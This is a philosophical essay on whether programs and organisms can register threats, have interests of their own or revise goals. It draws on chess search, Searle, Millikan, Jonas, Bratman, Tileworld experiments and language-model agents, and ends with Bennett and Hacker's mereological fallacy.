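Suppose White has a queen on d1 and a king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, a rook on e8, and an undefended knight on d5. Black's program passes, and White's queen takes the knight. The program has now reached its depth limit and, like Micro-Max, searches only captures from here on. Black cannot recapture, so the program records a threat to the knight.

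The alarm is false because once White's queen leaves the back rank, Black's rook mates on e1. A program that acts on the alarm uses a move to rescue a piece that White could not safely take. A slightly deeper search would find the mate and cancel the alarm.

Programs also miss threats that lie just beyond the shortened search. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu tested this on 434 positions in which one side can force mate in four moves. A program that cut three plies from its search after a pass found 379 of the mates, while one that cut one ply found 433. The program played the attacker, so it mostly missed threats when searching the defender's turns. It let the defender pass, found no threat within the shorter search, and treated the defender as safe. In their improved version, when a pass appears safe, the program still searches the real moves, one ply less deeply than usual. This version found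 431 of the mates.

The improvement also deals with zugzwang, where a player is in trouble only because passing is illegal. Put White's king on d5 with a pawn on e4, and Black's king on f4 with a pawn on e5. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other, so whoever has to move loses a pawn. If Black's program tries a pass in its search, White has to move and loses a pawn, so the program may rate the position as good for Black. The pass correctly shows that White threatens nothing, but Black still isn't safe, because the harm comes from having to move. Micro-Max ignores the result of the pass when few pieces remain, because zugzwang is more common then.

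These mistakes matter because, if error were impossible, representing a threat would be the same as reacting to something. If a state is about whatever sets it off, then the smoke alarm's ringing means "fire or burnt toast", and the alarm is never wrong. To call the alarm wrong, we need a standard that excludes some of the things that set it off.

For a chess program, much of that standard comes from the rules of chess. Whether White can safely take the knight depends on the position and the rules, regardless of what the program outputs or its users believe. The program also corrects its own evaluations by this standard, because the result of a deeper search replaces that of a shallower one. But the rules do not make losing a knight bad *for the program*.

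### Borrowed purposes

One answer is that the interest belongs to the people who use the program. Searle (1980) notes in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that we say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or that a door knows when to open. He explains that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", so we find it natural to speak figuratively as if they had our own mental states.

Philosophers call meaning that depends on someone else's use *derived intentionality*. Ink marks on a page, for example, are about rain only because people use them that way. A person's belief that it is raining has *original intentionality*, because its meaning does not come from anyone else's use of it. The teaching notes *Searle* apply the distinction to a chess computer, which they describe as too simple to have any intentionality beyond what it derives from its programmers.

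In his main argument, Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. He is doing everything a computer would do in running the program, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. One reply, a version of the level claim, is that the man is only a part of the system and the system is what understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

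That does not follow, because something can be true of a process in a man's head without being true of the man. Suppose the rulebook encodes a chess program, and he works through a null move without knowing that the symbols have anything to do with chess. He arrives at the symbol for "queen takes f7, mate". The symbol fits the position and affects which symbol he passes out of the room, but he does not care about the mate, and nobody else in the room seems to either. The example is therefore much more convincing as an argument that the system has no interests than as an argument that it cannot register possible harms. Searle would deny that it registers them, since he thinks the symbols mean nothing until somebody interprets them.

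A program can find things its users didn't know, even if its symbols get their meaning from those users. People decide which marks on a calculator stand for which numbers, but 17 × 23 is 391 whatever they decide. Similarly, the users of a chess program may decide that a certain pattern stands for a knight on d5, and the program may then find a danger to the knight that none of them had noticed.

It is harder to argue that the program has purposes of its own, since it avoids checkmate only because its programmers wanted it to. Dennett has replied that natural selection built people too. If being built to do something makes a purpose borrowed, then human purposes are also borrowed.

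### What a state is for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) that a thing's function is, roughly, whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind has survived. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals to live and reproduce. A heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping, so this account allows for error.

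Fred Dretske, in *Misrepresentation* (1986), discussed a case that involves both a bacterium and a threat. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downwards towards the north, so bacteria that follow it swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into the oxygen, where they die. (Microbiologists have since found bacteria in northern waters that swim the other way, so the biology is less tidy than the example.)

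The bacterium near the bar magnet may not have got anything wrong. If its own magnet indicates only the direction of the local field, it does so correctly, and the bacterium is merely unlucky. Dretske saw this as a serious difficulty. Millikan answered it in *Biosemantics* (1989) by looking at how the rest of the bacterium uses the magnet. Swimming in the magnet's direction helped the bacterium's ancestors only when it led to water with little oxygen. So the magnet's position represents where such water lies, and near the bar magnet it represents this wrongly.

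In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave more weight to what an individual learns. Suppose a rat has an internal state that occurs when a light is on. Pressing a lever brings food only while the light is on. As the rat learns this, the state comes to control the pressing *because* it indicates the light. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the light and can fail to perform it.

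Training shapes a network in a similar way. In the Sokoban network described earlier, rewards strengthened connections that led to solved levels. A hand-written chess program has no such history, but its threat-detecting routine has a function because a programmer intended it to have one. Millikan counts this as a real function, though a derived one.

History is an odd basis for function, however. Suppose a faulty disk accidentally writes a file that matches the trained network's bit for bit. The two networks would play identically, but no training would have shaped the second. On a strict historical account, no part of the second network has a function, so it cannot register a threat, correctly or incorrectly. Millikan accepts the same conclusion about a duplicate of a human being that forms by chance.

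The bigger problem for explaining interests is that a function need not benefit the individual that has it. A honeybee's barbed sting defends the colony, but a bee that stings a mammal dies. Selection explains what the sting is for, but that doesn't make stinging good for the bee. These accounts explain how a state can be wrong better than they explain why anything is bad for the system itself.

### Something to lose

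In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Hans Jonas argued that an organism has a concern with what happens to it because its existence depends on its own activity. It must keep taking in matter and rebuilding itself, and once it stops for good, it no longer exists as an organism. A machine still exists when someone switches it off, so on this view a torpedo that steers towards its target has no such concern, however well it steers.

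Evan Thompson developed the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007). Sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium's metabolism needs it, not because of anything in the chemistry of sugar.

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-maintenance alone is all or nothing, because a system either keeps itself going or doesn't. Self-maintenance therefore doesn't explain how anything could be better or worse for a system while it survives. Di Paolo added a requirement he called adaptivity: the system must be able to detect when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and act to counter the drift. A threat can then be defined, without reference to users or ancestors, as something that pushes the organism towards those limits.

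By this standard, nothing on the chessboard threatens the program, because whether it keeps running does not depend on whether it wins. Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) defends the related view that consciousness depends on being alive. He argues that software is separate from hardware in an ordinary computer, whereas what a brain does is very hard to separate from what it is. The separation of software from hardware also matters for interests, because people can stop a program, copy it and restart it elsewhere without harming it. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course, but more plausible if systems become more like brains or living things.

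But an engineer could make a program's existence depend on how well it performs. For example, a chess program could pay for its own server time with prize money, and its operator could delete every copy if the money ran out. Losing games would then endanger the program. Jonas could reply that it still does not build its own parts. But then precariousness would not be what gives an organism interests, and he would have to explain why an organism gets interests from making its own proteins while a program does not get them from paying for its own servers.

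A stranger consequence of the simplest version of this view is that a grandmaster's king is never under threat *for her* either, since checkmate does not bring her any closer to death. Di Paolo and Thompson can answer that people maintain more than their bodies, including habits and social roles. That is plausible, but it weakens the case against software. If maintaining one's life as a chess player can be a source of interests, metabolism is no longer the only thing that separates the grandmaster from the program.

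### A goal is enough

On the functionalist view, a harm is whatever frustrates a goal that guides the system's behaviour. The program has a goal of winning, on this view, because it scores positions by how well they serve that goal and uses the scores to choose its moves.

The best argument for this view is that changing the goal changes what the system avoids. Suppose a memory fault reverses the sign of every score, and the program again faces the queen on h5. If it passes, White still gives mate on f7, but the program now plays to allow the mate. Anyone who predicts that it will defend f7 will be wrong, even though its users still want to win, its programmers designed it to avoid mate, and losing is no more dangerous to it than before.

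Someone who thinks history matters can reply that the program is malfunctioning, which is also true. That description is based on what the program is for, while the other is based on what it is doing.

Critics object that this makes it too easy for a system to have goals. Searle's thermostat has a set temperature and acts to restore it, but few people think a cold room harms the thermostat. A functionalist can answer that a simple thermostat fails the first condition because it registers only the present temperature. That limitation prevents thermostats from discovering threats, but it does not show that they have no interests.

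*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues against the idea that software has nothing at stake. It argues that language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a way of making plans, have beliefs and desires according to several leading theories of mind. According to some leading theories of wellbeing, things go badly for anyone whose desires go unsatisfied. Together these theories imply that things can go badly for some existing programs, and the paper argues that this may be true even if the programs are not conscious. The conclusion depends on these theories, and someone who agrees with Jonas will take it as a reason to reject one of them. But critics then have to say what a desire needs besides its role in guiding behaviour.

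The four answers give different verdicts on whether a system can have an interest of its own:

| Source of the interest | Hand-written chess program | Trained network | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mind's purposes (Searle) | No, borrowed from people | No, borrowed from people | No, unless it has causal powers like those of a brain |
| Selection or learning (Millikan, Dretske) | Only a function derived from its designers | Arguably, from training | Yes for Millikan, from evolution; not by Dretske's test of learning |
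| Self-maintenance (Jonas, Thompson, Di Paolo) | No | No | Yes, if it also regulates itself |
| A goal that guides behaviour (functionalism) | Yes, winning | Yes, if a goal guides it | Only if some state in it works as a goal |

Millikan's account and the appeal to self-maintenance can both give a stronger case for saying that a bacterium faces threats than for saying that a hand-written chess program does. Neither therefore supports the view that programs face threats but cells cannot. The functionalist answer is the most likely to rank the program above the cell, but even that ranking depends on what biologists find inside the cell.

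A threat to the program's king is different from a threat to the program. The commentator claimed only the first, and a goal seems to be enough for that. Deletion would threaten the program itself, if it has any interest in going on, but an ordinary chess engine contains nothing that represents deletion. It can represent a harm that has not happened, and be wrong about it, but only a harm to its position on the board. A bacterium much more plausibly has something to lose, but it is doubtful whether it registers harms that have not happened yet or only responds to the chemicals around it.

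## When does a system revise a goal rather than merely change state?

The commentator in the opening example said the chess program had given up on winning a pawn. A running program changes state billions of times a second, but hardly any of those changes amount to giving up a goal. Goal revision means replacing, dropping or re-ranking a goal because of something the system has registered. The six changes below are ordered from least to most like a change of mind.

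| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A reading | A thermostat registers 18 degrees instead of 20 | The temperature it aims for |
| A set-point | Someone turns the thermostat's dial from 20 to 22 | The reading |
| The means | A heating controller finds a valve stuck and shuts down the whole system to cool the house | The goal of a comfortable house |
| A subgoal | A chess program stops going after a pawn because it has found a trap | The goal of winning |
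| The ranking of goals | A hospital robot learns that a patient's drug is overdue and takes the medicine round before the lunches | Both deliveries are still goals |
| A final goal | A man who wants revenge on his brother, for its own sake, learns what his brother went through and stops wanting it | The man |

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) argued that it is legitimate to say that a thermostat has beliefs, though he admitted saying so "partly as a provocation". His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature and off when it is a degree above. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on.

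On this description, turning the dial doesn't change the goal, which is still that the room should be OK. It only changes which temperatures count as OK. McCarthy also considered a slightly richer description, in which the thermostat has one belief about the temperature and another about what it should be. Turning the dial then changes the thermostat's goal. He wasn't sure which description was better. On either one, though, a person makes the change, and it isn't a response to anything the thermostat has registered.

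The stuck valve example comes from McCarthy's own house. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered which of his thermostats had a false belief, but none of them did. One controller had tried to turn off the hot water and failed because the valve had jammed. The household turned off the whole system until the house cooled, then let upstairs and downstairs warm up together. McCarthy remarked that the system was physically capable of doing the same, but had neither the knowledge nor the will. A better controller would have detected that its action had failed and tried something else without changing its goal.

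### Turning from attack to defence

A chess engine can seem to change its goal mid-game. Suppose a program playing White values its best attacking move at +2 and its best defensive move at +1, so it attacks. Black's reply opens a line towards White's king, and now the best attacking move is worth −3 and the best defensive move 0. The program defends, and a commentator says that it no longer wants to win and is trying to survive.

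The program applied the same rule both times, which was to play the move with the highest value:

max(+2, +1) = +2, so it attacks;

max(−3, 0) = 0, so it defends.

The scoring routine didn't change between the two moves, and checkmating Black would have had the same very high value in both positions. Attack and defence were both means to a good result. If someone put the earlier position back on the board, the program would attack again.

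The memory fault described earlier, which reversed the sign of every score, did change the program's final goal. Restoring the old position would not restore the old play, because the program would now be trying to lose. But the program did not revise its goal in this case either, because it did not register the fault.

The commentator's remark that the program had "given up on winning the pawn" is harder to assess. An ordinary engine chooses afresh on every turn. It may attack a pawn for five moves without storing any aim of winning it, because each move scored highest at the time. If the sixth move does something else, the engine has not dropped an aim, because it never had one. The remark fits better within a single search. At a depth of six moves, the program's best line may win the pawn, but at a depth of seven the program may find that the capture loses a rook. It then replaces a provisional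 plan because of what it found. The commentator therefore had better reason to say that the program considered its replies than that it gave something up.

### Criteria for revising a goal

The examples suggest three criteria:

- *A separate goal state.* The system has a state that works as a goal and can change while its beliefs stay the same.
- *A relevant cause.* The goal changes because the system has registered information that bears on it, such as that the goal is out of reach, conflicts with another goal, or no longer serves its purpose.
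- *A single bearer.* The system that had the old goal is the one that has the new goal.

McCarthy's paper is relevant to the separate goal state because in it he asks what it means to change one part of a mind and leave the rest alone. He imagines a quantity that depends on three others. When all three equal 1, the result is 3, and when the first is 2 and the others are still 1, the result is 5. So "If the first had been 2, the result would have been 5" is true if we hold the other two fixed. Someone could object that in the real world, changing the first might also change the second. McCarthy answers that such statements are true or false within a model that keeps the quantities separate, and that we accept them when we have good reason to accept the model. For example, two ski instructors can settle whether a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees, since they share a theory of skiing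 that treats knees and weight as separate.

He applied this to intentions. On his account, a machine's output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different.

The thermostat has a separate goal state in this sense. At a reading of 18 degrees, it turns the heat on if the dial is at 20 and off if the dial is at 16. A chess program that only looks up moves in a list has no such state. Nothing in it could be changed from "win" to "lose" without also changing what it registers about the board, so someone would have to rewrite the list to make it play losing moves.

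A programmer's names for things don't show whether a program has goals. In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) recalls an old complaint by the AI researcher Drew McDermott about programs that supposedly had goals and plans because they contained variables called "goal" and "plan". To count as a goal, a state has to function as one, as the dial does.

The requirement that the change have a relevant cause is harder to meet. Many modern thermostats lower their own set-point, say from 20 to 16°C, when a motion sensor detects nobody at home. The sensor reading causes the change, but an empty house bears on the goal only for the owner, who heats the house for the people in it. The thermostat just has a rule that connects a sensor to a setting. If the owner leaves a sick dog asleep in the kitchen, the thermostat will still lower the temperature, because nothing in it represents whom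 the heat is for.

A controller that used warmth to keep the occupants comfortable, and counted the dog as an occupant, would leave the setting at 20. When it did lower the set-point, "because nobody needs the heat" would describe its internal process as well as its designer's reasoning. Many devices could fall between these two, and there is probably no sharp line. The word "revises" fits better the more fully a system represents the reason for its goal.

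This creates a problem for final goals, which by definition serve no further purpose. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold that we can use information to work out how to get what we want, but that information alone can't determine what we want. They would say that the man in the table already had another desire, perhaps to avoid hurting anyone who had suffered, and that what he learned brought the two desires into conflict. If so, he only re-ranked the goals he already had.

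With a program, we could look for the standard by which it judges its goals. If we found one, it would be natural to call that standard the program's final goal, and the process that revises everything else would leave it alone. But a system might have several final goals and no master standard. It could then revise a final goal for a reason, by dropping whichever one clashed most with the rest. People often seem to be like this. The Humean can call the result a re-ranking, although a goal that falls to the bottom and never again affects what the system does is hard to tell from one that has gone.

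A goal is revised only if the same system held the old goal and now holds the new one, which is easy to see with hardware. If a technician replaces a thermostat set to 20 with another set to 22, the house gets warmer, but neither thermostat has changed its goal.

### Commitment and reconsideration

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of what it is to hold on to a goal. He argued that intentions are more than strong desires. I can reasonably want both to have lunch with a colleague at half past twelve and to catch the noon train to see a friend, but I can't reasonably *intend* to do both once I know that they clash.

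Suppose I decide to take the train. The intention gives me problems to solve, such as how to get a ticket. It also rules things out, so when the colleague suggests lunch, I don't weigh lunch against the train as if I were still undecided. The intention also persists, so I don't ask myself every few minutes whether to go, though I will think again if the train is cancelled.

Bratman thought that creatures like us need such commitments because we have little time to think and because our plans depend on one another. My friend can arrange to meet me only if she can count on my still intending to come. But I'll sometimes stick to a plan that I would have dropped if I had thought about it again, which looks slightly irrational on that occasion. Bratman answered that a habit of not reconsidering can be reasonable even when it occasionally leads to a worse choice.

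Programmers turned this account into a software design called the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI program keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it would like to achieve and what it has committed itself to, so it has a separate goal state by design. It repeatedly updates its beliefs from its inputs, carries out the next step of its current plan and, at certain points, checks whether to keep its intentions. McDermott's complaint still applies, since a list called "intentions" might do nothing that Bratman described. But one can test for that by checking whether an entry on the list stops the program from pursuing incompatible options, and whether the entry stays on the list until the program reconsiders.

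Ideally, such a program would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its decision, but it usually can't determine when that is without reconsidering.

### Bold and cautious agents

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for studying questions like this. A robot moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while objects appear and disappear unpredictably. The experimenter can adjust both the robot and the world. Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best way for the robot to manage its own reasoning would depend largely on the world it was in.

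Kinny and Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified Tileworld where an agent had to reach holes before they vanished. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered at every opportunity. They measured how much of the available score each agent collected as the world changed faster.

The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time checking plans that were still good. The cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because they detected sooner that a hole had gone or a better one had appeared.

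A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, and each step or bout of thinking takes one tick of the clock. The bold agent thinks once and then walks, arriving at tick 11. The cautious agent thinks before every step and arrives at tick 20. If the hole lasts for fifteen ticks, only the bold agent scores. If the hole disappears after four ticks, the bold agent keeps walking and reaches an empty square at tick 11. The cautious agent finds out at tick 5, so it has six more ticks than the bold agent to spend on another hole.

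An agent that abandons one hole for another because of what it finds on the grid has revised a subgoal, even if it looks again only when its schedule tells it to. An agent that switched to a different hole every ten ticks would change its target just as often without revising anything. In both cases, the agent's final goal is to score points. The experimenters chose that goal, and nothing that happens on the grid can alter it.

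The experiments also show that changing course often is not a sign that a system has a more sophisticated relation to its goals. The chess engine that chooses afresh on every move is as cautious as an agent can be, and for that reason it barely has intentions. A system needs some resistance to change before we can say that it has given something up.

### A system that monitors its own thinking

Kinny and Georgeff set how bold or cautious each Tileworld agent was, then compared the results to see which policy suited which world. An agent could in principle use its own results to adjust its policy. For example, if its last fifty reconsiderations had changed its target only once, it could start to reconsider less often.

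That would be a simple case of what Sloman calls *meta-management*. *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (Sloman, 2002) describes up to three layers that a mind may have, which evolved at different times. The oldest is reactive, the next is deliberative, and the newest, meta-management, monitors, evaluates and partly redirects what goes on in the other two. Sloman suggests that some animals have only the reactive layer and that rats may lack meta-management.

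An agent that learns to reconsider less often changes how it thinks but keeps the same goals. Sloman's fuller design, however, has components that compare motives and a store of standards and values. With these, a system could detect that two of its goals conflict and demote one. The design also includes a filter that keeps new motives from interrupting slow deliberation unless their urgency exceeds a variable threshold. Bratman's intentions protect a plan in a similar way.

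Someone who has made a silly mistake in a public lecture may resolve to stop thinking about it but still go over it all night. Sloman calls such states, in which the meta-management layer partly loses control of attention, tertiary emotions. A system can therefore resolve to drop a goal without dropping it. If it crosses the goal off its list but keeps pursuing it, it has revised the list but not the goal.

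The design also has an alarm system, which recognises simple patterns and can interrupt everything else at once. Such an alarm may be all that makes an animal stop feeding and run from a shadow. Sloman contrasts an inherited, automatic escape with one that looks the same from outside but comes from a system that understands what the threat implies and decides to flee. In the automatic case, the animal may not have revised any goal. If it resumes feeding as soon as the alarm stops, it probably kept the goal of feeding throughout the interruption.

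Monitoring one's own goals probably makes it easier to revise them well, but it doesn't seem to be required. The Tileworld agents drop their targets without it. The man in the table may hear about his brother's life and find, some weeks later, that his wish for revenge has gone, without ever having examined it.

### Is adapting a policy revising a goal?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) develops in detail the earlier definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

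Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with a probability of 90%, and on the left otherwise. Its chances of getting the cheese are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70;

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

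So the mouse should go right. If the experimenters instead put the cheese in the left square with the same 90% probability, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned this over repeated trials will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four.

The mouse wanted cheese both times it adapted its policy, so adapting a policy is not the same as revising a goal. As in the stuck valve case, the mouse found a new means to the same end. Its adaptation is our evidence that it has a *constant* goal, and the proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that agents always do whatever best serves their goals.

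The method can still help to detect a change of goal, because it includes a test of what an agent values for its own sake. To find out whether the mouse cares which square it ends up in or only about the cheese, the experimenters could make the cheese independent of the mouse's position and let the mouse learn this. If it then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means. The experimenters could repeat such tests on the same mouse later. If in spring it adapts to whatever affects its chances of cheese, but by winter it adapts to whatever affects its warmth, even when warmth has no connection with cheese, then its final goal has changed. The tests wouldn't show why it changed, so they can't distinguish a revised goal from one altered by a head injury.

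Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat much like the light switch discussed earlier. It isn't an agent by itself, but it counts as one together with the process that created it. They also say that once a network trained by reward stops changing, it is generally not an agent by itself, but the training process is. This bears on who revises the goal when engineers retrain a network with different rewards. The network ends up pursuing something else, but the engineers had the reason for the change.

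Another of their examples is a system that recommends content and aims to maximise *predicted* clicks, using a model of the user to make the predictions. If that model was fitted to past data, a change in how people respond to what they see will eventually change the predictions, and therefore the system's target, without anyone editing the goal. We could say the goal has changed because the target has, or that it hasn't because the system is still maximising predicted clicks. This is McCarthy's difficulty with the dial again. Whether a goal has changed can depend on how broadly we describe it, so we should say which state of the system we mean by "the goal" before calling something a revision.

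Kenton and colleagues' method also has difficulty identifying which agent has a goal. In one common design for learning programs, an "actor" chooses actions using feedback from a "critic", which estimates future rewards. A detailed causal model of this design contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model of the same system contains only one, and Kenton and colleagues regard both as accurate. In another case, a robot helps a human and shares the human's goal, and the method wrongly assigns all of their decisions to a single agent. So what looks like one agent revising its goal may, in a more detailed model, be one part of the system gaining influence over another.

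### Whose goal changes in a language model?

People disagree about whether language models have any goals to revise. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether such models have beliefs, desires and intentions into whether they have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. For goals, dispositions matter at least as much as representations, since a model summarising the plot of *Hamlet* may represent a character's goal without being disposed to pursue it.

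In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the term "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are like printing presses. On this view, models pass on what people have written, and even their new sentences may inherit their meaning from human text. If this view is right, a model's announcement that it has changed its mind is no more evidence about the model's goals than a novel is about the goals of the press that printed it. Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism up to a point, then raise a difficulty for it about how models could refer to new things.

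Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only when certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have the right kinds. Their argument is about the intentions needed to mean something, and a system could lack all of those and still have a goal in the modest sense that the Tileworld agents do.

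For a language model, that modest sense is easiest to apply to an agent, meaning a program that calls the model again and again to choose its next action. Imagine that an office manager tells such an agent to find the cheapest supplier of desk chairs, and that by the end of the day it is looking for the fastest supplier instead. This could have happened in several ways:

- The manager changed "cheapest" to "fastest" in the instructions. She turned the dial.
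- The agent condensed its long record of the day to save space, and the word "cheapest" dropped out. It lost the goal and did not reject it.
- The agent read hundreds of pages about delivery times and gradually began to sort suppliers by speed, although none of those pages gave it a reason to. Its goal drifted.
- The agent read an email saying that new staff would have nowhere to sit on Monday. It may have revised its goal.

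The agent's own explanation won't reliably distinguish the last two cases, because a model can give a good reason for an action that had a different cause, as the earlier experiments on written reasoning showed. But with software, unlike with people, the researcher can save the agent's state just before the change and run many copies from that point. Some copies get the email about Monday, some get an equally long email about parking, and some get an email saying that nobody needs the chairs until spring. If the agent switches to speed only after the email about Monday, the email's content caused the switch. If it switches just as often after the email about parking, the goal drifted.

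Even a clear result might show only that the agent dropped a subgoal. Perhaps its goal was always to give the manager what she needs, and cheapness was a means to that, like White's attack. One could check this by adapting the test Kenton and colleagues designed for the mouse and telling the agent that the manager no longer needs any chairs. If it stops looking, it didn't want cheap chairs for their own sake.

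It is also unclear what "the agent" refers to. The trained network is a poor candidate, because a company can use the same network in thousands of conversations at once. If it were helping a buyer pay less in one conversation and a seller charge more in another, it would need to have both goals. The strengths of its connections also don't normally change during a conversation, so nothing in the network could record a change of goal. The hardware is a poor candidate too, because different machines may process successive messages.

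The best candidate for the bearer of a goal is probably the running process for a particular conversation, including its instructions, its notes and its record of events so far. This process is a virtual machine, so it can persist while the hardware beneath it changes. On this view, the agents helping the buyer and the seller are two bearers with opposite goals. If someone copies a conversation and only one copy reads the email about Monday, that copy has revised its goal and the other has kept it.

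This candidate also gives a sensible result when a user asks for a story about a knight who renounces revenge. The knight's final goal changes in the text, but the process that writes the text is trying to write a story throughout.

The case is harder when the company replaces the network halfway through a conversation, so that a different network reads the same instructions and notes. If the agent begins to prefer fast suppliers at exactly that moment, with no new information about the chairs, then the company has done much the same as the technician who replaced one thermostat with another.

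## Is it a logical mistake to say that a neuron decides?

When a monkey chooses between two targets, a neuroscientist can say that the monkey decided, that its brain decided, or that certain neurons in its brain did. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that only the first makes sense. On their view, "the neuron decided" is meaningless rather than false. If they are right, the capacity claim can be settled without studying neurons.

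Bennett and Hacker (2006) use the term "mereological fallacy" for the mistake of applying to part of an animal a word that makes sense only of the whole animal. Mereology is the study of parts and wholes. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, they give the examples of a clock, which keeps time although no single part of its mechanism does, and an aeroplane, which flies although its engines don't. They trace the point back to Aristotle, who thought it better to say that a man learns or feels pity than that his soul does. They also admit in a note that the mistake isn't strictly a fallacy, because a fallacy is a bad inference and this is a misuse of words that leads people into bad inferences.

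### From behaviour to nonsense

The examples of clocks and aeroplanes prove little, because many words apply both to a whole and to its parts. A woman digests her lunch, and so does her stomach. Bennett and Hacker accept this, and also that a leg can hurt. So they need a reason to think that "decides", like "keeps time" and unlike "digests", applies only to the whole. They find one in Wittgenstein, who wrote that we can say of something that it sees, is deaf or has sensations only if it is a living human being or behaves like one.

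The argument behind this remark is about evidence. Researchers can discover that a pattern of brain activity goes with pain only if they can already tell who is in pain. They can't always tell by using another correlation, because the first correlation had to be discovered without one. Ultimately, they rely on behaviour such as crying out, nursing a limb and complaining. Bennett and Hacker call such behaviour a *criterion*, meaning that it counts as evidence of pain because of what the word "pain" means.

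They infer that a psychological word makes sense only when applied to something that could behave in ways that meet the word's criteria. There is no such thing as an oyster behaving thoughtfully, so on their view "the oyster is thinking" makes no sense, and so cannot even be false. A small girl who sees the cat run under the sofa can go over and look for it, and can look puzzled if it has gone, but her prefrontal cortex can do none of these things.

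This isn't behaviourism, since a person can be in pain and hide it. *‘Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …’* (2024), a chapter on the mereological fallacy, notes that Wittgenstein thought the connection between pain and pain behaviour was conceptual but denied that it was entailment.

### Does behaviour fix the limits of the word?

We probably learn "decides" from the behaviour of whole people, but that doesn't show that the word can never apply to anything that behaves differently. People first recognised acids by their sour taste, and chemists now use the word for liquids that nobody could safely taste. Bennett and Hacker reply that chemists gave "acid" a new definition, and that neuroscientists are free to do the same with "decides", but most of them intend the ordinary sense and then break the rules for using it. If so, whether neuroscientists are making a logical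 mistake depends partly on what they mean by the word, which we can only find out by studying how they use it.

The emphasis on parts is also hard to justify. A white blood cell crawls after a bacterium, changes course when the bacterium does, and swallows it. A free-living amoeba hunts in much the same way. If behaviour determines which words make sense, the same words should apply to both cells, even though only the white blood cell is part of an animal. Bennett and Hacker would presumably say that neither cell decides anything, but then the reason would be that the cells' behaviour is too limited, whether or not they are parts of something bigger.

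Their treatment of computers confirms this. They say that applying psychological words to a computer is a mistake, but not a mereological one, because a computer isn't part of an animal. In their view, nothing literally calculates when a computer produces a result or when someone uses a slide rule, because calculating requires a grasp of concepts and knowledge of rules.

So anyone who accepts the commentator's remarks about the chess program can't use this argument to dismiss the neuroscientist's remarks about neurons. Bennett and Hacker would agree that the transistors consider nothing, but they also reject the commentator's description of the program. Their comparison with the slide rule is weak here, because the search in the worked chess example recorded positions that might arise and compared them, and a slide rule does neither.

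Trigg and Kalish (2011) present a more modest version of this view in *Explaining How the Mind Works*. They distinguish between what thinking is and what has to happen in the brain for a creature to think. They are happy to call the brain processes "cognitive", because those processes enable a person to think and remember, but they reject the idea that the processes *are* the thinking. A neuroscientist could follow this advice with a small change of wording, by writing that the monkey's decision depended on certain neurons. But the advice doesn't show that a neuron couldn't also decide. Trigg and Kalish say that they offer no new arguments on whether psychological words can apply to the brain, and refer readers to Bennett and Hacker.

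### Ever simpler subagents

Dennett agreed that no part of a brain has beliefs in the full sense, but he defended a weaker use of the word in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), his comment on Bennett and Hacker's book. Bennett and Hacker quote his comparison with a young child who "can sort of believe that her Daddy is a doctor". He thought that part of a brain can similarly sort of believe that there is an open door ahead.

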